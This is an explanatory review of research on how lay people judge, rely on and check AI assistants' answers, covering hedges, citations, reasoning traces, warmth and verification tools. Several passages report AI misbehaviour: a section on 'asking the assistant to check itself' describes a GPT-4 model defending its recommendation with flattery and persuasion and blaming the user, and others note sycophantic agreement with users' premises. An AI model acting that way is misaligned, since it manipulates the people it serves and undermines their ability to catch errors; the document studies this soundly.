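*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) more closely reflected how people encounter errors in practice, because the false answers came after a run of good ones. Its 917 participants answered questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, while others also had an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos itself. For one group, the assistant answered honestly for two rounds of three questions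 each, then gave plausible false answers in the third round without warning.

In that third round, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the questions right, roughly 30 points below people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Among people who had watched it, the false answers lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. People chose for themselves whether to watch, so the watchers may simply have been more careful. In the round with false answers, participants skipped the relevant part for 45% of questions about short videos and 60% of questions about longer ones.

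Some people seemed to notice when the assistant was dishonest. The share of answers for which people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video roughly doubled for short videos, to 15.7%, and rose from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had an honest assistant, a dishonest one or none.

These participants had little reason to expect false answers. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) instead tested people who had already seen the AI fail. In this Microsoft Research experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random price decided whether each bid succeeded, and successful bidders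 paid that price instead of their own bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth.

People who had seen more failures bid only slightly less to use the tool. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just watched, a try was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, so the value fell by 20 cents while the average bid fell by 6. Bids were also low throughout, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves or disliked gambling. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not willingness to believe a wrong answer.

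Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems less predictable. The difference was about a cent and could have been due to chance.

### When copying is the better bet

It is rational to follow an adviser who is usually right, and most assistants are right much more often than the ones in these experiments. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 20.6% of GPT-4o's replies to real users contained at least one major false claim, whereas Shaw and Nave had rigged the same model to be wrong about half the time. For two versions of GPT-5, the figures were 11.6% and 4.8%. Newer models have replaced all three. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, replies with a factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6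 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*.

Shaw and Nave's first study provides enough numbers to work out what their participants' behaviour would be worth with a better assistant. With access to an assistant that is right a share *a* of the time, their expected score is

score with access = 71.0% × a + 31.5% × (1 − a)

People working alone scored 45.8%, and a person who copied every answer would score *a*. The table is based on the assumption that people would behave the same way whatever the error rate.

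| Assistant is right | Working alone | Behaving like the participants | Copying every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

Access to the assistant helps people if it is right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment, half of its advice was wrong, and people still did better with it than without it. Copying every answer beats working alone if the assistant is right more than 46% of the time, and beats what the participants did if it is right more than about 52% of the time. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the participants' main mistake would be not opening it on nearly half of the puzzles.

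The puzzles were designed to trip people up, but the same thing happens on a broader set of questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. Individual lay participants got 43.5% right, and a small model, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who overruled the model on only those questions would therefore have scored about 9 percentage points higher than someone who always copied it, and anyone less skilled at choosing when to overrule it could easily have scored lower.

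Thinking also takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, include that cost in a rule for when a rational person should accept an AI's answer without working on the problem:

accept if P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar, and solving the problem takes effort worth 20 cents. Right and wrong answers differ by two dollars, so the effort is worth 0.20 ÷ 2, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. A person who would be right 80% of the time should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right more than 70% of the time. In an experiment that pays pennies, copying the AI can be a sensible way to save effort.

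But by the same rule, saving effort is a weaker reason to copy when more is at stake. If the reward and the penalty are each $100, the allowance for effort shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point. Saving effort therefore can't justify copying an answer about whether to take two medicines together. Copying may still be right if the assistant is more likely to be correct than the user, but that depends entirely on its accuracy on that kind of question, which the user usually doesn't know.

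### Can people pick out the errors if it pays?

Copying every AI answer is the best policy only for people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Critics of the argument that copying is rational can therefore reply that people fail to tell these answers apart even when they are paid to.

The film experiments support this reply, since even when paid, people with AI were much less accurate than people without it. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about what the model scored alone. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could have been chance, although the second suggestion gave them an alternative to consider.

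Shaw and Nave's paid group is a mixed case. They became much better at rejecting bad advice, yet averaged over both kinds of puzzle they solved 63.3% with the assistant and 64.2% without it. What they gained from its right answers they lost again on the wrong ones. (The unaided figure rests on a single puzzle per person, so the true difference could be a few points either way.)

Holstein and colleagues found that people were much better at telling when to rely on an AI. Participants identified objects in distorted photographs, with advice from an image classifier. When they were paid in the ordinary way, for correct answers, they accepted the advice without trying the problem themselves on 73% of the images where the AI did better than people, and on only 22% of those where people did better. Participants had two advantages over someone reading a chatbot's reply, because the screen showed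 how confident the classifier was, from "very low" to "very high", and they could look at the picture themselves.

People can tell right AI answers from wrong ones when they benefit from doing so, provided they have something to judge by, such as a meaningful confidence rating or the evidence itself. An assistant's ordinary prose helps them less, and some of its features mislead them (the next section covers these).

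None of these experiments shows what happens when errors are rare. Suppose people accept 80% of an assistant's wrong answers. They would end up with 40 false beliefs per hundred questions if half of its answers were wrong, and four if one in twenty were wrong. But the acceptance rate might change as errors become rarer. People might become less watchful after a long run of good answers, as the video experiment suggests, or a rare error might stand out more. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right. They also paid participants very little, and people may take more care over a mortgage than over a 10-cent question about a film.

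Accepting an AI answer doesn't show what a person thought of it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle false AI answers and found that nearly all measured reliance, while few directly measured doubt or checking. They also found very little evidence from the settings where handling false answers matters most, such as a company's own customer-service chatbot.

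### Rejecting answers that are right

People also reject good advice. In some experiments, such as the older ones that Berger and colleagues pooled, this mistake is more common than accepting bad advice. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' study insisted on solving for themselves about a quarter of the images on which the AI did better than people.

People who know a subject can be more likely to reject correct AI answers (under-reliance). In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and lay participants made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was correct but came without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 20.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the lay participants. A written explanation of the AI's reasoning removed the measurable difference between the groups.

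The strongest evidence that people judge AI answers well comes from trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Teams replaced a right answer with an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer from an AI. These figures suggest that players rarely trusted the AI too much and were slightly too reluctant to accept its correct answers.

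The team members were not typical lay users, however. They had competed for about three years on average, and they could discuss each answer and compare two AIs. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more often, over 10% of the time.

The 1.7% figure covers only questions where the team started with the right answer, so it leaves out the situation most like a lay user's. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so taking its answer was still the best choice for a team without a better one. But even these expert players accepted many wrong answers when they were unsure.

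## What makes an AI answer look right to a layperson?

Lay users, like the trivia players when they were unsure, often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. They can then judge the AI's answer only by its length, how sure it sounds, and whether it gives reasons or cites anything.

A feature that makes an answer look right is a useful sign of accuracy only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. Otherwise it only makes people more willing to accept any answer. Most features researchers have tested also raise belief in wrong answers.

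### Length and the reader's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence (*Nature Machine Intelligence*; announced by UC Irvine, 2025). They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For short trivia answers, they fed the answer back to the model, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

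Without seeing these numbers, each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The first 122 people saw explanations in the model's default style. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not do measurably better than the rest.

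Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, though the unusually hard questions may account for some of that.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and in length (no reasons, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of typically 64 to 115 words). Readers' confidence rose with each step in certainty and in length, but the extra words did not help them spot errors. Their ratings scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

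Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound surer than they should. The people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones. And once a model has written an answer, it continues with whatever text is likely to follow, which usually supports the answer.

Fluency is an even weaker sign of accuracy than length, because nearly every AI answer is fluent. Readers have some reason to doubt a misspelt, rambling email from a stranger, but an assistant's wrong answers are about as well written as its right ones.

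### Does it help when the assistant sounds unsure?

People respond strongly to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers with different openings. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", more than for "pretty sure". People seem to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, which is a problem because most wrong answers have no hedge.

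Readers could use an answer's wording to judge it if the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, with "not sure" paired with low confidence and "sure" with high. For all three models, readers' estimates in this subset were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

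Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change how accurately people answered the questions themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who doesn't have a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

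Hedges may help people more when they can check other sources. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but").

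| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

The first group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58% is how often people reached the same answer on their own. Only the first-person hedges made a measurable difference compared with the AI without hedges.

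The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both, which suggests that seeing some hedges made them more careful with every answer.

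But the random hedges helped only because the AI was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is nearly always right, they would mostly lead people to waste time or reject correct answers. Even with the hedges, participants did no better than people who had no AI.

Hedges are somewhat informative but not very reliable. The confidence behind a given phrase varies from task to task, and Liu and Cohan found that for many models it was higher on tasks where the model was more accurate overall. The correlation was 0.63 for GPT-5 but close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So "I think" can signal more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one, and a reader new to the subject may not know whether it is easy or hard.

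### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and sources help people judge answers. They prepared responses with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, then told 308 US adults that the responses came from an AI called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. Its responses came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links.

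| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to be the ones that sounded plausible.

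Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so how good an explanation seemed didn't help them tell whether the answer was right. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% wrote a question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when there was an explanation.

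Sources helped people more than explanations did, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people got 44.5% of the questions right with the bare answer, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. When an answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources seems to have undone much of their benefit, as agreement was 68% with sources alone and 77% with both.

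The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and they mostly led to accurate pages, so people who opened them could find the mistake. Most participants never opened any. Real assistants sometimes cite pages that do not support the answer, so it matters whether bad citations also sway people.

Citations affect how much trust laypeople report in an AI answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Replies had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations found through a web search on the reply, while others saw irrelevant citations taken from someone else's questions.

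In one study, replies with citations got higher trust ratings, even when the citations were random. One citation raised trust as much as five. People trusted random citations less than relevant ones, so some of them noticed the difference. When participants hovered over a random citation's number to see the link's address, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for replies without citations (7.73). The study didn't measure whether the replies were correct, so it can't show how many false beliefs the citations caused. But it suggests that citations make an answer more believable to people who don't check them, even when the linked pages are irrelevant.

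### Which mistakes readers notice

Sometimes an explanation contains evidence that the answer is wrong. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half.

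People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation provides. However, the contradictions arose by accident and involved only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made a difference.

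Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in some of the AI reasoning they showed to participants. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in the situation was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three kinds of flaw. Participants then said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

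| Reasoning | Said there was an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Left out a necessary step or fact | 39.4% |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% |

Taking the first row as the false-alarm rate, people's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Omissions are harder to notice because no sentence in the answer is wrong. If an assistant recommends a painkiller without mentioning that it is dangerous to combine with a medicine the user already takes, a user who doesn't know about the interaction has no reason to object.

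Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models produced without any planted errors. When Park and colleagues asked the same models to look for errors, omissions were the hardest for them to detect, as they were for readers. Checking an answer with a second AI may therefore fail to reveal an omission that the reader overlooked.

Some of the omissions may have been harmless, since people routinely skip steps that seem obvious. But participants answered a direct question about errors, which probably made them more alert than someone reading an answer at home.

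People also reported errors more often when the reasoning sounded tentative (50.4% of the time with words like "perhaps") than when it sounded confident (40.5% with words like "definitely"). These figures include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms when the tone was confident. Tone had no measurable effect on how much people said they trusted the system.

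### Watching the model reason

Many recent models write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but research cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) has found that traces do not always reflect what the model computed, and that models can reach correct answers after traces that make no sense.

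Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't check. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and showed them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Participants had enough background to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

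| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an AI's full reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for people who saw arguments on both sides and 0.16 for people who saw only the answer. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures for traces don't support this.

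Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that some kind of reasoning helps these readers than that one kind helps more than another. The participants also had relevant schooling, and someone who has forgotten all their physics might get less out of a reasoning trace.

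Readers' sense that they had understood the reasoning was unreliable. Participants said the material helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the actual traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. Clear traces persuaded people more than they should have, and a confusing trace may have been a sign of a wrong answer in this experiment.

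### Friendly answers and agreeable ones

An AI assistant can sound conversational whether or not its information is correct. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one ready-made question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

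People trusted an AI assistant more when it used a conversational style. Liao and Sundar trace this effect to a common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgment, which the conversational style made less active. All of the assistant's answers were false, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a friendly tone also helps people accept true answers.

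Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that warmth made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Warmth may even indicate that an answer is less reliable. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to give warm, satisfying responses made them less accurate and more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear).

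Agreement with the user's own view has the least direct evidence of these features. In the experiment with moral verdicts, people who agreed more with the system's verdict trusted the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to have reported an error. Finding an error may have made them agree less, since they answered the question about errors first, so this result doesn't show that agreement made people careless. Those who missed a planted flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who found one rated their trust at 1.99.

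Ding and colleagues found that people trusted replies to political questions more than replies to other questions. They suspect that people phrased the political questions to fit what they already believed, and that the chatbot's replies went along with the phrasing. Similarly, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that AI systems are more likely to accept misinformation when the question already assumes it. If someone asks why a vaccine causes an illness it does not cause, a reply that accepts the premise looks like independent confirmation of the user's own claim.

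Training may also make assistants more flattering, because the raters prefer answers that agree with them. But none of these experiments varied flattery separately from the answer's content, so they don't show how much flattery alone increases people's belief in an answer.

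## Do people check AI answers, and what gets them to check?

A wrong answer can read just like a right one, so careful users have to check answers against something outside the conversation. Nearly all users say they check at least some of the time. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time but not always, 39 never did and 14 always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reading the sources the chatbot had given.

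Participants in another survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), reported much more checking. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content and 51.6% chose numbers, while only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. The earlier survey also used the word "always", but its figure was 1.4%. The samples differ, but people may also take "always verify facts" to describe a good habit rather than what they did last week, so records of behaviour are better evidence.

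### What people do

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

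Google's summaries appear more often when people type a question, and a person with a simple question may not need to click on anything. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates, found that the differences in click rates remained after controlling for key features of the search. Clicks also don't capture all checking, since a reader can compare the summary with the text snippets below it.

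People open few sources in chatbots too. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any assistant tested, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with assistants whose references were less accurate.

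Users question answers more often inside the chat. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 replies that people wrote after an assistant gave them a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A language model sorted the replies. In a sample of the replies it had marked as checking or disputing, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

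The 28.7% is hard to compare with Pew's 1%. The chat records leave out checks people made elsewhere and people who read the answer and left without replying. Users had also chosen to share many of the conversations publicly. And when users ask "Are you sure?", they are only consulting the assistant again.

Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable replies, users questioned or disputed about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). This may be because faulty code, unlike faulty writing, often fails visibly.

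Many answers also give people little to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Their method for detecting these appeals was wrong about a third of the time, and the saved records may lack some links that users saw, but answers still mentioned evidence far more often than they linked to it.

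### A chatbot beside a search engine

Yazan and colleagues tested how people check AI answers when doing so takes a single click. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and half of these answers were wrong. A button below the answer opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

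On each question, a little over 60% of participants opened at least one other page. This is far more than in Pew's records, but the participants knew about the tracking and had a search button in front of them. Most people who began the study also dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed rarely followed the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary websites they visited.

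Whether people checked answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at other sources and more likely to send the chatbot another message. There was no measurable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. They visited websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but that belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

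In one experiment, participants relied on a chatbot's wrong answers even though they could all search. The odds that a participant chose the right option were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The experiment can't show whether search reduced this reliance, because it had no group without search.

People who visited more websites were not measurably more accurate. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. For example, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, so a quick search can seem to confirm the wrong answer. Searching probably works better on ordinary questions.

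Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who consult several tools may be better at such questions anyway.

Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, but had no measurable effect on whether they checked it. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, which would be consistent with the finding that it had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

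### When checking is worth the trouble

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A rational user would check an answer only if

chance of error × loss from acting on the error > cost of checking

Suppose one person asks an assistant for the title of a film they half remember, and another asks what dose of a medicine to give a child. The numbers below are invented.

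| | Film title | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Loss from acting on a wrong answer | $3 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss without checking | $0.30 | $400 |
| Cost of checking | $0.50 (a short search) | $5 (a call to a pharmacist) |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The film title is five times as likely to be wrong as the dose, but checking it would, on average, take more trouble than it saves. Calling about the dose would be worthwhile unless the chance of error were below one in 4,000.

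The table assumes that a check always reveals an error. If a check reveals only half of errors, the expected benefit is half as large, which is still $200 for the dose. A bad check can also do harm. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched online to assess false or misleading news became more likely to believe it. Asking a pharmacist about a dose is therefore a better check than reading the first page of search results.

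By this rule, some of the low click rates in Pew's records may be sensible, since many searches have as little at stake as the film title. People distinguish between high and low stakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. The chance of error is harder to judge because users usually can't see it, and someone who thinks the dose has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong will not make the call.

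At work, the person who could check an AI answer may not be the one harmed by a mistake in it. Axios cites research from March 2026 which found that service workers didn't check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios also notes that double-checking can take up the time an AI tool saves.

### Asking the assistant to check itself

The easiest check is to type "Are you sure?" in the same chat. But a model tends to produce text that supports what it has already written, and asking again doesn't supply a fact that was missing from its training text.

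*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, the study of Boston Consulting Group professionals that Axios reported, shows how such an exchange can go. Its authors include Kate Kellogg of MIT and Steven Randazzo and Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

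When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its credibility and more arguments. Some replies shifted the blame to the consultant. In one, the model apologised for the confusion and then wrote, "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

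Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model may have been defending a reasonable recommendation. A count of tactics also doesn't measure how often the model changed a consultant's mind. The participants were professionals working on a business problem, so the results may not carry over to lay users. A patient questioning a diagnosis would have less knowledge to draw on, but might also give up before the model had written much to persuade them.

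Assistants can also fail in the opposite way, by giving in to a user who is wrong. One participant in *Verification Without Distrust* found it suspicious when a chatbot apologises after a complaint and "follows my way without proper logical reasoning". The reply to "Are you sure?" is useful only if the model stands by its right answers more often than its wrong ones, so users learn nothing from asking a model that always defends its answers or always backs down.

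A follow-up message may be more useful if it brings in new evidence. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot could search the web, and people who sent it more messages were slightly more accurate. Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the output, though a second model can miss the same omissions as the reader.

### Warnings and confidence labels

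A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is meant to make people doubtful enough to check. It is easy to add and quick to read, but it appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help people tell which ones are wrong. Users may also already know that AI makes mistakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of users recalled getting at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

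Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed. In one experiment they cite, medical students who saw the ChatGPT warning followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the falsehoods they read. The drawback of general scepticism is that it also makes people doubt correct answers. More specific warnings look more promising. People who read descriptions of where a system tended to fail got better at finding its errors in three kinds of task.

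Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence label can vary from one answer to the next, so people can use an accurate one to see which answers most need checking. Warren and colleagues tested several designs on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with either a right or a wrong answer. The conversation included a high or low confidence label, a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or none of these.

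The labels and icons had only a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the design. The experiment measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a label would lead anyone to check a second source.

People also disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer would be worse than no label for a user like her.

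Another approach is to highlight the doubtful parts of an answer so readers know which ones to check. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

### Tools that make checking easier

Liao and Sundar's experiment, in which an AI assistant gave 477 people false health information, also tested whether a verification tool would help. Some participants saw only a small warning icon. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, and some of them had to click it. The rest had no aid.

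McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust in the assistant. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, which nearly half of participants did when they had the option. People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so the tool may not explain all of the difference between them and the others. The experiment also could not show how people react when a check confirms a right answer. A compulsory check doesn't depend on people's curiosity, but it requires a click and some reading for every answer, including the correct ones.

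A tool can make checking easier still by putting the evidence next to the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes one for chatbots that analyse records of events, such as clicks on a website. Users can hover over a claim in the chatbot's report to see the steps and results behind it. In two online experiments, these links tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate than they did with no explanation. When the tool also highlighted inconsistencies, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate.

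Both effects are in the right direction, but this tool could check each claim against a table of data, and no such table exists for most questions lay users ask, such as whether a rash is dangerous.

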